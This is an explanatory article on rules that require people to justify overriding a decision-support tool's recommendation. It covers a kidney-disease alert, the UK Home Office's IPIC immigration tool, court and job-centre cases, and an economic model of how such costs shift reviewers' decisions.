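# Requiring reasons for overriding AI recommendations: effects on acceptance, and alternative designs

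## What an override-justification rule is

An override-justification rule in a decision-support tool requires users to give a reason when they depart from the tool's recommendation. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use such rules where software proposes an action and a human makes the final decision. Many of these tools let users agree with a click and require an explanation only when they disagree. Defenders point out that people often reject good advice for poor reasons. Critics worry that having to explain disagreement makes people agree too readily, including when the tool is wrong. The practice is older than current AI, and much of the evidence comes from guideline prompts and statistical scores. That evidence is useful for understanding how people behave, but it doesn't show how good AI advice is today.

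### One patient, one screen

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen of this kind that ran in 15 primary care clinics from February 2021 to February 2022. The software applied clinical guidelines without AI, but an AI tool could use the same buttons.

A doctor opens the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease whose systolic blood pressure is above 140 today and was at least once in the past two years. An alert interrupts the doctor with an explanation of why it appeared, links to the guidelines, and two preselected orders: 5 mg of lisinopril (a blood pressure drug) and a routine blood test.

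If the doctor agrees, clicking "accept" moves the orders into a shopping cart, where the doctor signs them, holds them for later or cancels them, without having to give a reason. If the doctor disagrees, they click "do not order" and must choose a reason from a list: will repeat the blood pressure measurement, will order a different dose, will discuss with the patient, will review the chart, or other. They can also add a comment. Clicking "remind me next visit" closes the alert without any justification, and doctors did this 182 times in 1,243 alerts. Samal and colleagues think these doctors may have been short of time or may have been avoiding giving a reason.

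The lisinopril order is a **recommendation**, meaning an action that a tool proposes for a particular case. A score or prediction shown without a proposed action is not a recommendation. The emergency department tool evaluated in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) turns predictions into recommendations. Its algorithms estimate a patient's probability of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and fixed thresholds, which people chose, convert those probabilities into a proposed urgency level from 1 to 5. Nurses see the proposed level and can assign a different one.

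An **acceptance** is a final human decision that matches the recommendation, and an **override** is a final human decision that departs from it. A click on an alert does not always reflect the final decision. Doctors clicked to override 742 of the 1,243 kidney alerts (59.6%), but some of the comments they typed, such as "done" and "already discussed", look like agreement. Conversely, they signed only about a third of the orders they had put in the cart. Patients whose doctors saw the alerts received care in line with the advice more often than patients whose doctors did not (49.9% against 34.6%), partly through orders placed outside the alert. The advice may well have influenced doctors who had clicked to reject it.

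**Override-only justification** requires a reason when a person overrides a recommendation but not when they accept it. The kidney alert worked this way, though it had a workaround. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a 2018 design for handling chemical exposures in which a nurse either agrees with an AI triage recommendation or disagrees and gives a reason. Britain's Home Office has used the same rule in immigration cases. **Two-way justification** requires a reason for either decision. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) applied such a rule to students revising their own writing, who had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each AI suggestion. Two-way justification is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before or while they use advice.

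An interface can favour acceptance without asking anyone for a reason. Tao and colleagues point out that writing assistants often return a long list of suggestions followed by a single offer to apply them all. A user can accept everything with one click, but accepting only the good suggestions means evaluating and acting on each one.

An override-only rule need not make overriding much slower than accepting. In the kidney alert, accepting and signing took about as many clicks as declining and picking a reason. The important factor is the **deviation cost**, meaning the extra burden on a reviewer who overrides instead of accepting, such as time, effort, scrutiny or expected blame. Picking a reason from a menu takes a second or two, but writing a paragraph that a manager will read takes longer and exposes the reviewer to more scrutiny.

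### How the rules differ

The least demanding form of justification is a tick box confirming that the reviewer has considered the advice. Next is a **reason code**, which the reviewer chooses from a fixed list. Free text takes more effort but can record facts that the list doesn't cover. People avoid typing it when they can. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts, prescribers chose the code "other" 98 times but typed an explanation only 18 times. The most demanding form is sign-off by a second person, which takes a colleague's time and may be refused.

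Some rules require a reason, while others only request one. The kidney alert was a "hard stop", meaning the doctor had to accept, defer or give a reason before going on. Two Saudi hospitals had an optional menu of eleven reasons for overriding drug alerts, and the 2022 study *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found no recorded reason for 37.7% of some 4.2 million overridden alerts. An optional menu probably adds little work for a hurried reviewer, but it leaves many overrides unexplained.

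Override-justification rules also differ in who reads the reasons and what happens as a result. A reason may go to the tool's developers, an auditor, the reviewer's own manager, or nobody. The reader matters because a reviewer who expects a manager to read the reason has to think about how it will look. The organisation may correct the tool, reverse the decision, question the reviewer, or file the reason and take no further action.

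Rules also differ in how long each choice can be changed. A doctor who accepted the kidney recommendation could cancel the order in the cart or discontinue it after signing, while a doctor who deferred saw the alert again at the next visit. Being able to reverse a choice helps only if somebody notices the mistake. Samal and colleagues examined eight medication orders that doctors had later stopped with "error" as the reason. In four of them the patient had raised the problem, one after finding losartan, a drug the patient had never taken, on a visit summary. A tool could also treat the two choices unequally, for example by locking acceptances immediately while letting a supervisor undo overrides. That would favour the recommendation, in addition to any effect of requiring reasons.

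### Why organisations ask for reasons

One purpose of requiring reasons is to improve the tool. Doctors who overrode the kidney alert typed comments such as "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) and "angioedema to ACE!", which reports dangerous swelling caused by the class of drug the alert recommended. Comments like these can expose faulty logic or missing data. Others, such as "home BP excellent", look more like **private information**, facts about a case that are available to the reviewer but not to the tool. European banking guidelines, reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, tell banks to monitor the **override rate**, the share of all recommendations that reviewers override, and to improve the model when overrides are numerous.

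Another purpose is to create an audit trail. Article 172(3) of the EU's capital requirements regulation, as quoted by the European Banking Authority (EBA), covers the models that sort loans into risk grades. It requires banks to document each override and record who was responsible for it. Banks must also analyse how loans performed after an override, including the record of each person who made overrides. Those people therefore know that their overrides can be traced to them.

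The remaining purpose is to discourage careless overrides. Under the banking guidelines, if overrides significantly weaken a model's predictive power, the bank must act to make sure that staff apply them correctly. In medicine, the concern is patient safety. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate because the drug combinations exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure.

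Of these aims, only discouraging careless overrides requires people to justify overrides but not acceptances. An audit trail is more complete with reasons for both choices, and a developer might learn something from a bad reason for accepting. The natural argument for asking only people who override is that it saves time. A disagreement is a sign that either the tool or the person is wrong, whereas explaining every routine agreement would take time for little benefit. This argument is fair as long as the one-sided requirement does not change people's decisions.

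### The four possible results

A recommendation can be correct or mistaken, and the reviewer can accept or override it.

| | Recommendation correct | Recommendation mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Right acceptance | Wrong acceptance |
| **Reviewer overrides** | Wrong override | Right override |

A **wrong acceptance** means following a mistaken recommendation, and a **wrong override** means departing from a correct one. Researchers often call these over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This classification is simplest when there are only two possible actions. With five urgency levels, for example, a nurse can reject a mistaken 4 and choose an equally mistaken 5.

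Whether more acceptance is good or bad depends on these four cells. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw AI advice in one of four formats, and the advice was right on 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the plainest format to 66.9% with the fullest. This was because participants agreed more often, which helps when the advice is usually right, and not because they got better at spotting mistakes. Their overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than the average participant in any group.

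An acceptance rate on its own tells us very little about whether people are deciding well. Suppose a change to a screen produces four extra acceptances, spread over correct and mistaken advice in proportion to how often each occurs. If the tool is right 75% of the time, three of the four replace wrong overrides and one is a wrong acceptance. If it is right only 25% of the time, one replaces a wrong override and three are wrong acceptances. Even at 75%, the extra acceptances do more harm than good if a wrong acceptance does more than three times the damage of a wrong override.

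It also doesn't show whether the advice had any influence, since the reviewer might have made the same choice anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses this by counting acceptance only when the person's initial decision differed from the AI's. When a dataset didn't include initial decisions, the researchers used a control group that decided without AI to estimate how much room there was for change.

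### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even against other evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which the person never consults easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence but follows the tool anyway. On their account, the term "bias" applies only when some contrary evidence is available, so a reviewer who accepts a mistaken recommendation that nothing in the file contradicts has not shown automation bias. They also report, from a 2010 review, that the bias tends to grow when a tool recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis.

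Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in a 2023 study, summarised in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. These gaps overstate the harm from bad suggestions because they also include the help from good ones. Training in AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with 20 hours of AI training scored 84.9% when ChatGPT's advice was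 free of errors and 73.3% when the advice for half of the cases contained planted errors.

The opposite tendency is **algorithm aversion**, the rejection of good automated advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were especially reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Choosing a forecaster differs from deciding whether to override a single recommendation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is closer to that decision. Teams answering questions with AI help erred in both directions, missing 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer and being misled by bad advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two rates have different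 bases, and the second rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

### The question about one-sided reasons

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bias in the Loop* why requiring a justification might affect decisions. If only one answer requires a justification or triggers a follow-up question, people are likely to notice and drift towards an answer that takes less work. Survey researchers have long seen respondents do this.

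Whether reviewers of AI recommendations do the same is an empirical matter that involves two questions. The first is whether requiring reasons only for overrides raises acceptance, compared with the same tool and cases under no rule or under a rule that requires reasons for either decision. If it does, the second is whether the harm from additional wrong acceptances exceeds the harm avoided through fewer wrong overrides. Higher acceptance doesn't settle the second question, because the reviewer might have been wrong to override in the additional cases.

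## Public systems that ask for reasons only from those who disagree

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement steps for people subject to immigration control, such as preparing someone for removal from the country. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation, and has to give a reason only for a rejection.

Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from freedom of information requests. In October 2024, after a year of asking, campaigners obtained training manuals, which Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes at length. This is a formal complaint to Britain's data protection regulator, so the account comes from opponents of the tool, and the Home Office had blacked out many passages in the manuals. The descriptions of buttons, menus and deadlines are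 still specific enough to show how the rule works.

### What the tool recommends

IPIC applies "business rules", which are conditions that include or exclude cases, and uses no machine learning. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the same regulator, quotes the Home Office's evidence on the process in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). A rule starts with the widest possible pool of records, managers narrow the pool to suit their priorities, and the tool returns the results in order of priority. The Home Office wants to save staff from searching for the next case to act on.

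The Home Office piloted three sets of rules in 2016 and has added others since 2019. Privacy International found six areas of work in the manuals:

- preparing people for removal
- handling people who failed to get status under the EU Settlement Scheme, Britain's post-Brexit residence scheme
- moving people on immigration bail to digital reporting
- choosing steps for people who attend reporting centres, which have included voluntary departure, emergency travel documents and detention on arrival
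- tracing people who have absconded
- passing details to other public bodies, which may then charge for medical treatment or look into benefit claims

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and that it plays no part in decisions to grant bail, set bail conditions or impose removal directions. Privacy International accepts that this may be strictly true, but argues that a recommendation that someone is suitable for an enforcement step leads to the step itself. How much the recommendations influence later decisions affects how much harm results when a caseworker accepts a wrong one. The mistake may do little harm if several people examine the case again before anyone acts, but someone may lose their liberty if later staff assume that the first caseworker checked the file.

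### Accept, reject or hold

A manager sets up a working group for one kind of enforcement action and assigns caseworkers to it. ("Manager" is a level of access to the software, not necessarily a senior post.) Under the rules for preparing removals, a "get next" function sets the order in which cases appear, and users can filter the queue by age or nationality.

The caseworker then opens a case and sees tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The Home Office tells caseworkers, in its manual for these rules, to check the department's main case databases as well before deciding whether IPIC has recommended the person appropriately. The caseworker has three choices.

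| | Accept | Reject | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reason** | None | Compulsory menu choice, with an optional text box | Compulsory menu choice |
| **Work in other systems** | Staff must enter the action in the core casework system | Caseworker must update other records so that the recommendation does not recur | None described |
| **Time to change the choice** | 5 days | 20 days | Until someone accepts or rejects the case |

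The menu for rejections is headed "why do you want to reject this case". The Home Office blacked out every option except the last, "reason not listed". The caseworker can type an explanation in a box below the menu. Privacy International presumes that the box is meant for people who choose "reason not listed", but under the removal rules nobody has to fill it in.

Earlier accounts made the requirement sound more demanding. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, published in October 2024, says that officials "have to provide an explanation" when they reject a recommendation, which a reader could easily take to mean a written one. The summary of the 2025 complaint has similar wording. Only the detailed description makes clear that officials must choose from a menu and that adding text is optional. The difference matters for anyone who cites IPIC as an example of a burdensome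 rule, because the kidney alert showed that picking a reason from a list can take no longer than accepting.

Accepting the recommendation is the only choice an IPIC caseworker can make without giving a reason. Doctors could defer the kidney alert without one, but a caseworker who puts a case on hold must choose a reason from a menu that includes "manager escalation". An unsure caseworker can ask for help, but only by giving a reason and bringing the case to a manager's attention. The Home Office tells staff in its manual to hold cases only for a short time.

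The details of IPIC vary across the tool, so no single manual describes all of it. In EU Settlement Scheme cases, accepted and rejected cases both stay open until the next weekly batch arrives, so the 5-day and 20-day periods don't apply. The rules for sharing data with other public bodies have no hold option, and a caseworker whose reason isn't on the list apparently does have to give an explanation.

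### How much harder is it to reject?

Choosing a reason from the menu takes little effort, so if rejecting a recommendation is burdensome, the burden probably comes from something else, perhaps the extra record-keeping. A caseworker who rejects a removal recommendation must update other Home Office systems, or IPIC may put the same person forward again. That could take far longer than choosing a reason, especially if the caseworker has to correct old data. The updates are also useful, since correcting the records may spare the person another mistaken recommendation.

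However, accepting a recommendation may also create work. The Home Office told the ICO that staff still have to add an accepted recommendation to the core casework system before the action happens. Under the digital reporting rules, users who accept must complete the person's setup, so rejecting could easily be quicker in those cases. Nobody has published timings for either route, and it isn't clear whether the person who accepts a recommendation always does the follow-up work. If a colleague does it, accepting with one click takes the caseworker little effort.

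The different time limits are harder to interpret. Privacy International counts them, along with the one-sided request for reasons, among the "design nudges" that favour acceptance. Suppose a caseworker wrongly accepts one recommendation and wrongly rejects another on 1 March. The caseworker can change the acceptance until about 6 March and the rejection until about 21 March. If a colleague points out both mistakes on 10 March, the caseworker can correct only the rejection in the tool.

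This favours the recommendation in the final result, but does not make it harder to reject a case on the day. A nervous caseworker might even reject more readily, knowing there are 20 days to reconsider. The Home Office may simply want accepted cases to move on quickly. If acceptance does need a further manual step, staff could also stop a mistaken action after the five days, provided somebody looks at the case again. The digital reporting manual allows staff to change accepted cases only when someone has made a mistake, and contains no guidance on when to reverse a rejection.

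Supervision may matter more than the menu or the time limits. Managers can produce reports on all activity in IPIC over periods from a week to six months, and staff can look up whether a past recommendation was accepted, rejected or held. The Home Office keeps recommendations for at least five years. Under the data-sharing rules, acceptances get some scrutiny because managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either kind before approving the batch.

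The same manual has a notice asking managers to tell the team that runs the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected". Privacy International could not find out how many is too many. Its complaint mentions this notice for only one set of rules and describes no matching notice about too many acceptances. Such a warning makes sense because a burst of rejections often means that a rule has gone wrong, and the team can fix it. Nothing in the complaint suggests that caseworkers face discipline for rejecting cases. But caseworkers who hear that managers report high rejection numbers may not realise that the reports are about the rules rather than about them. The complaint contains no interviews with caseworkers that would show whether they do.

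### The Home Office's reply

According to the removal manual, the purpose of asking for reasons is "to assist in identifying issues in the business rules and/or data". Asking only about rejections makes some sense for that purpose. For example, a caseworker who rejects a case because the person has an outstanding asylum claim has found either a record missing from the data or a condition missing from the rules.

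The Home Office also told the ICO that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It said it checks a random sample of data and rules every year. These statements date from 2023 and 2024, before the complaint, so they do not directly answer the argument about nudges.

The claim about targets is narrow, because an office can have no target for acceptances and still push its staff to clear cases quickly. Privacy International worries about "punishing targets and casework backlogs", which could mean pressure to finish a certain number of cases. If careful checking takes twenty minutes and agreeing takes one, staff under that pressure have a reason to agree.

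Staff are also encouraged to reject bad recommendations, but Privacy International found no clear guidance in the manuals on how to weigh the facts to spot one. For detention, the law requires a fairly complex judgment about how soon the Home Office could remove the person, what risk they pose to the public and how vulnerable they are. An instruction to accept recommendations only where appropriate leaves nearly all of that judgment to the caseworker.

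The Home Office's own evaluation gives some reason to doubt that the menu served its stated purpose well. The evaluators recommended changing the list of rejection reasons because users chose "not listed" disproportionately often. Prescribers did much the same with "other" in the drug-alert study described earlier. If a user chooses "reason not listed" and leaves the text box empty, developers learn that the user disagreed but not why. The Home Office may have improved the list since then, but the later manuals still include this option.

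### Acceptance figures and the state of the complaint

The evaluation also comes closest to a published result on acceptance. In a redacted summary released by the Home Office to the legal charity Public Law Project, the evaluators reported an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International cites this as a sign that the Home Office had recognised the risk of rubber-stamping, but gives no percentage for either system.

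The phrase is weak evidence about the effect of asking for reasons. IPIC changed how the Home Office selected cases, how it presented them and how staff recorded decisions, all at the same time. If the new rules selected more suitable cases, caseworkers would probably have accepted more of them. The menu may also have raised acceptance, but comparing the old system with the whole new one cannot separate the two effects.

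The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool helped caseworkers decide every three months whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when it says it used the tool in all cases, and ended monitoring altogether in 0.9% of them. Privacy International presents this figure as evidence of poor human oversight.

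The 0.9% figure is not an override rate. The tool could recommend only that the person keep the ankle tag or move to a handheld tracking device, and the figure leaves out any cases where a caseworker overrode it by choosing the other option. The review forms also had no version for ending monitoring. The figure may well show that the options were too narrow, but it doesn't show how caseworkers responded to having to give reasons. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool saved effort, although a letter it sent in 2024 mentions a support tool in an individual's case.

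Some evidence about actual IPIC decisions comes from the law firm Duncan Lewis, which searched the Home Office files of its own clients, though the details are confidential. Privacy International says that the decisions concerned clear-cut cases, in which the person needed an emergency travel document or faced an obvious barrier to removal, and takes this as a sign of superficial review. But the review may not have been superficial, since caseworkers did reject some recommendations and a clear barrier should lead to a quick rejection. The more worrying cases would be those in which a caseworker accepted a recommendation despite serious but less obvious reasons against enforcement. We cannot tell from the clear-cut cases how many of those there were.

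Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025. It asked the regulator to investigate both tools and either stop the Home Office from using them to process personal data or make the department comply with data protection law. It argued, among other things, that caseworkers' review is too limited to count as meaningful human involvement. Computer Weekly's headline, *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, suggests that an investigation had begun, but the article establishes only that the group had complained. As of May 2026, Privacy International's public page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, reported no outcome.

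The ICO's 2024 notice does not settle the matter either. The regulator accepted the Home Office's statement that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the manuals and did not examine how carefully caseworkers review recommendations.

### Chinese courts and Polish job centres

A stricter rule may exist in China, but the evidence is poor. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. The newspaper based its report on an article by the head of the information centre at the Supreme People's Court.

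The court's published rules do not support this. Its December 2022 opinions on judicial AI allow AI output to serve only as a reference, and give users the right to decline AI help or stop using it at any time. A general duty to explain every rejection would fit poorly with that right. Perhaps the newspaper described an internal practice, or the court changed its approach later in the year. The nearest published duty is in 2020 guidance on precedent. When a party relies on one of the court's official guiding cases, the judgment must state whether the judges followed it and why. That is two-way justification, and it applies to a party's argument rather than a software recommendation. Until the text of the reported AI rule is available, it is safer to treat the rule as a press report than as an example of override-only justification in force.

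From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Caseworkers could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The group attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the system was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned the profiling the following year.

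Poland is a useful comparison because the reported explanations for leaving profiles unchanged would apply even without a reasons requirement. A caseworker who has a long queue or trusts the computer has cause to leave the profile alone whether or not changing it requires a reason. Fear of supervisors comes closest to a deviation cost, but it depends on what the supervisor does about a changed profile, not on whether the caseworker has to give a reason.

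### What a low override rate can mean

Neither the Polish figure nor an acceptance rate for IPIC, if the Home Office published one, would show whether asking for reasons had discouraged people from disagreeing. Three hypothetical offices each review 1,000 recommendations and override 10.

In the first office, the tool made 10 mistakes and the caseworkers overrode all of them. In the second, it made 100 mistakes and the caseworkers recognised 60, but they overrode only the 10 most obvious because they disliked having to defend a rejection. In the third, the tool also made 100 mistakes, but the caseworkers had so little time that they noticed only 10, all of which they overrode. All three offices have an override rate of 1%, and under a rule like IPIC's, each office's records would contain 10 rejections with a reason from the menu and 990 acceptances with no reason. Dropping the request for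 reasons might help the second office a good deal. It would do little for the third, which needs more staff or fewer cases, and in the first it could only add wrong overrides.

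## How a cost on disagreement changes a decision

Caseworkers who knowingly let a mistaken recommendation stand to avoid defending a rejection may be acting sensibly from their own point of view, because someone else would get most of the benefit of an override. Economists can use a model simple enough to solve on paper to work out how far the burden of defending a rejection shifts decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) builds on such a model, which the pair published in 2022 and in which a recommendation changes both what the reviewer knows and how bad a mistake is for the reviewer.

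### The threshold without a deviation cost

Suppose a doctor must either admit a patient overnight, which is the safe action, or send the patient home, which is the risky one. Sending home a patient who then deteriorates has a cost, c_II, and admitting a patient who would have been fine at home has a smaller cost, c_I. The other two outcomes have zero cost.

Let p be the doctor's estimate of the probability that the patient will deteriorate. Discharging the patient has an expected cost of p × c_II, and admitting the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. The two are equal when p reaches

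p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

This is the doctor's **decision threshold**, the probability of a bad outcome at which a reviewer switches from one action to the other. If harm is three times as bad as needless caution (c_I = 1 and c_II = 3), the threshold is 1/4, or 25%. The doctor discharges patients whose risk is below 25% and admits the rest, including many who would probably have been fine.

A recommendation ought to affect p. If the doctor thinks the risk is 20% and a reliable tool recommends admission, the doctor might raise the estimate to 35% and admit the patient. The doctor has learned something, and the threshold is still 25%. A deviation cost moves the threshold without giving the doctor any information about the patient.

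### A flat cost on every override

An extension of the 2022 model adds a cost, d, to every override, whether or not the override turns out to be right. Having to write a paragraph of reasons is a cost of this kind. When the tool recommends admission, discharging the patient now costs the doctor p × c_II + d. When the tool recommends discharge, the extra d falls on admission instead. Setting the expected costs equal again gives two thresholds:

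- after a recommendation to admit (safe): (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II)
- after a recommendation to discharge (risky): (c_I + d) / (c_I + c_II)

Neither threshold can go below 0 or above 1. The cost d is in the same units as the errors, so d = 0.2 means the doctor minds overriding one-fifth as much as admitting someone needlessly. At that value, the threshold for admitting falls from 25% to 20% after a recommendation to admit and rises to 30% after a recommendation to discharge.

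Suppose the tool recommends admitting a patient with a 22% risk. Discharge has an expected cost of 0.66 and admission 0.78, so the doctor should discharge the patient. Adding a cost of 0.20 for the override raises the cost of discharge to 0.86, so the doctor admits the patient instead. If the risk were 10%, discharge would cost 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and admission 0.90, so the doctor would still override the recommendation.

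A small cost d therefore changes the decision only when the two actions are nearly equally good. The doctor gives up an override only when its expected benefit is less than d, so the expected harm from each changed decision is also less than d.

Once d is above 1, the doctor follows a recommendation to admit even when certain that the patient would be fine at home, because overriding it has a higher cost than a needless admission, which has a cost of 1. The doctor follows a recommendation to discharge a patient who is certain to deteriorate only when d is above 3. So as the burden of giving reasons grows, people stop overriding needlessly cautious recommendations well before they stop overriding dangerous ones.

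### A cost only when the override goes wrong

In the main version of the 2022 model, overriding costs extra only if it turns out badly. A doctor who discharges a patient against the tool's advice pays nothing more if the patient recovers, but pays c_II plus a penalty, Δ_II, if the patient deteriorates. A doctor who admits a patient against the tool's advice pays c_I plus a penalty, Δ_I, if the admission was needless. The thresholds become:

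- after a recommendation to admit: c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)
- after a recommendation to discharge: (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

A penalty of 1 for a discharge that goes wrong gives a threshold of 1/5, or 20%, the same as a flat cost of 0.2, because a 20% chance of a penalty of 1 has an expected cost of 0.2. But the two have different effects when the doctor is certain that the patient will be fine. That doctor expects no penalty and always overrides. Even a penalty of 16 lowers the threshold only to 5%, and no penalty brings it to zero.

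McLaughlin and Spiess therefore think their main version describes fear of blame more realistically, and that the flat cost suits cases where a designer imposes a burden on every deviation. Requiring a reason imposes such a burden, although a real rule can combine both kinds of cost. Under the EU banking rules, documenting an override is a flat cost, while the later check on the loan matters mainly if the borrower defaults.

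The penalty for overriding may also be larger when the AI's recommendation is the cautious one. People notice when a doctor discharges a patient against the AI's recommendation and the patient deteriorates, but nobody finds out that an admitted patient would have been fine at home. Judges deciding on bail are in a similar position. A reviewer who worries about this will accept too many cautious recommendations but may override risky ones about as often as before.

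### Why a recommendation can have this effect by itself

The penalty can come from an institution, but the 2022 model also derives it from loss aversion, the finding in behavioural economics that people give more weight to losses than to equal gains. Whether a result feels like a loss depends on the comparison, and the model assumes that reviewers compare their result with what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation.

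Suppose the tool recommends admission and the doctor discharges the patient. Compared with following the tool, the doctor is worse off by c_II if the patient deteriorates and better off by c_I if the patient is fine. A loss-averse doctor multiplies the loss by λ > 1 but leaves the gain unchanged, so the threshold becomes c_I / (c_I + λc_II). This is the same as adding a penalty of Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II. By the same reasoning, Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I.

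If losses count twice as much as gains, the doctor's threshold is about 14% after a recommendation to admit and 40% after a recommendation to discharge, even when nobody asks for a reason or threatens an audit. If people do respond this way, removing the reason box would not bring the threshold back to 25%, because the doctor would still treat the recommendation as the default.

### More agreement and worse decisions

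In the 2022 model, if the tool's recommendations stay the same, a larger penalty for overriding never reduces the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, and usually raises it (Proposition 1). As the penalty grows without limit, wrong overrides disappear, because reviewers override only when they are sure. An organisation that wanted to prevent careless overrides would consider this a success.

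Proposition 2 is that the organisation's expected loss never falls as the penalty grows, and usually rises, because a reviewer who overrides less often uses less of their private information in decisions. The proof is that a reviewer who faces no penalty already uses the threshold that minimises expected loss, so moving the threshold in either direction cannot reduce that loss.

An example from the 2022 model lets us calculate the damage. The tool and the doctor each have a different measure of the patient's danger. The two measures are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The patient deteriorates if they add up to 1 or more. The doctor sees their own measure and the tool's recommendation, which is to admit if the tool's measure is above 0.5 and to discharge otherwise. The results below assume error costs of 1 and 3 and a flat cost of overriding.

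| Cost of overriding | Threshold after "admit" | Threshold after "discharge" | Override rate | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25% | 25% | n/a | 0.375 |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 22.5% | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0% | 75% | 6.3% | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.500 |

The loss counts only mistakes about patients and leaves out the doctor's cost of overriding.

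When overriding has no cost, the tool halves the average loss. A cost of 0.2 barely increases that loss. A cost of 1 is five times as large but increases the loss by 25 times as much, because it changes more decisions and the options in those additional decisions differ more in value. If the cost is above about 2.2, the hospital would do better to switch the tool off.

Raising the cost from 0 to 1 cuts wrong overrides from 7.8% of patients to 3.1%, but it also cuts right overrides from 17.2% to 9.4%. Each right override lost becomes a wrong acceptance, so counting only wrong overrides would be misleading here.

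Proposition 2 also covers settings in which every way of issuing recommendations leads to worse decisions than leaving the reviewer alone. This happens when the penalty is very large and the reviewer has much better information than the tool, because the reviewer then follows poor advice instead of their own good judgment. If the tool has much better information, following it can still lead to better decisions than deciding alone, even with a heavy penalty. A designer may be able to avoid some of the damage by withholding advice when the reviewer is likely to know better.

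McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues in which people with algorithmic help outperformed both people alone and algorithms alone in only 16 of 53 articles. Deviation costs are one possible explanation, but the people in many of these studies may instead have misjudged when to trust the algorithm.

### A cost on accepting as well

Now suppose that accepting a recommendation also costs something, a. After a recommendation to admit, the doctor compares p × c_II + d for discharge with (1 − p) × c_I + a for admission. The threshold is

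(c_I − (d − a)) / (c_I + c_II)

Only the difference between d, the cost of overriding, and a, the cost of accepting, affects the threshold. If overriding costs 0.5 and accepting costs 0.3, the threshold is 20%, the same as if overriding cost 0.2 and accepting cost nothing. If both cost 0.5, the threshold returns to 25%. This is the theoretical case for two-way justification, which gives the doctor more paperwork but no longer favours either answer.

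The costs have to be equal in practice, though, and asking the same question about both choices does not guarantee that. "I agree with the tool" takes a few seconds to type and may satisfy everyone, while a manager might read an explanation for overriding much more closely. If accepting instead takes longer than rejecting, as it may under IPIC's digital reporting rules, d − a is negative and the process encourages overrides.

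Blaming the doctor equally for all mistakes removes the pull towards the recommendation, but it also raises the threshold. Suppose the doctor faces a penalty of 1 for any mistake, whether it came from accepting or overriding. Needless caution now costs 2 and harm costs 4, so the threshold is 2/6, or 33%, whatever the tool recommends. The doctor therefore takes more risks than the hospital would like. To keep the threshold at 25%, the penalty for harm would have to be three times the penalty for needless caution, matching the ratio of the original costs.

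### Whether to check at all

So far, the doctor has known the patient's risk without any effort. In practice, a reviewer often has to open a file or make a phone call to find out whether a recommendation is wrong, and a deviation cost can make this not worth the effort.

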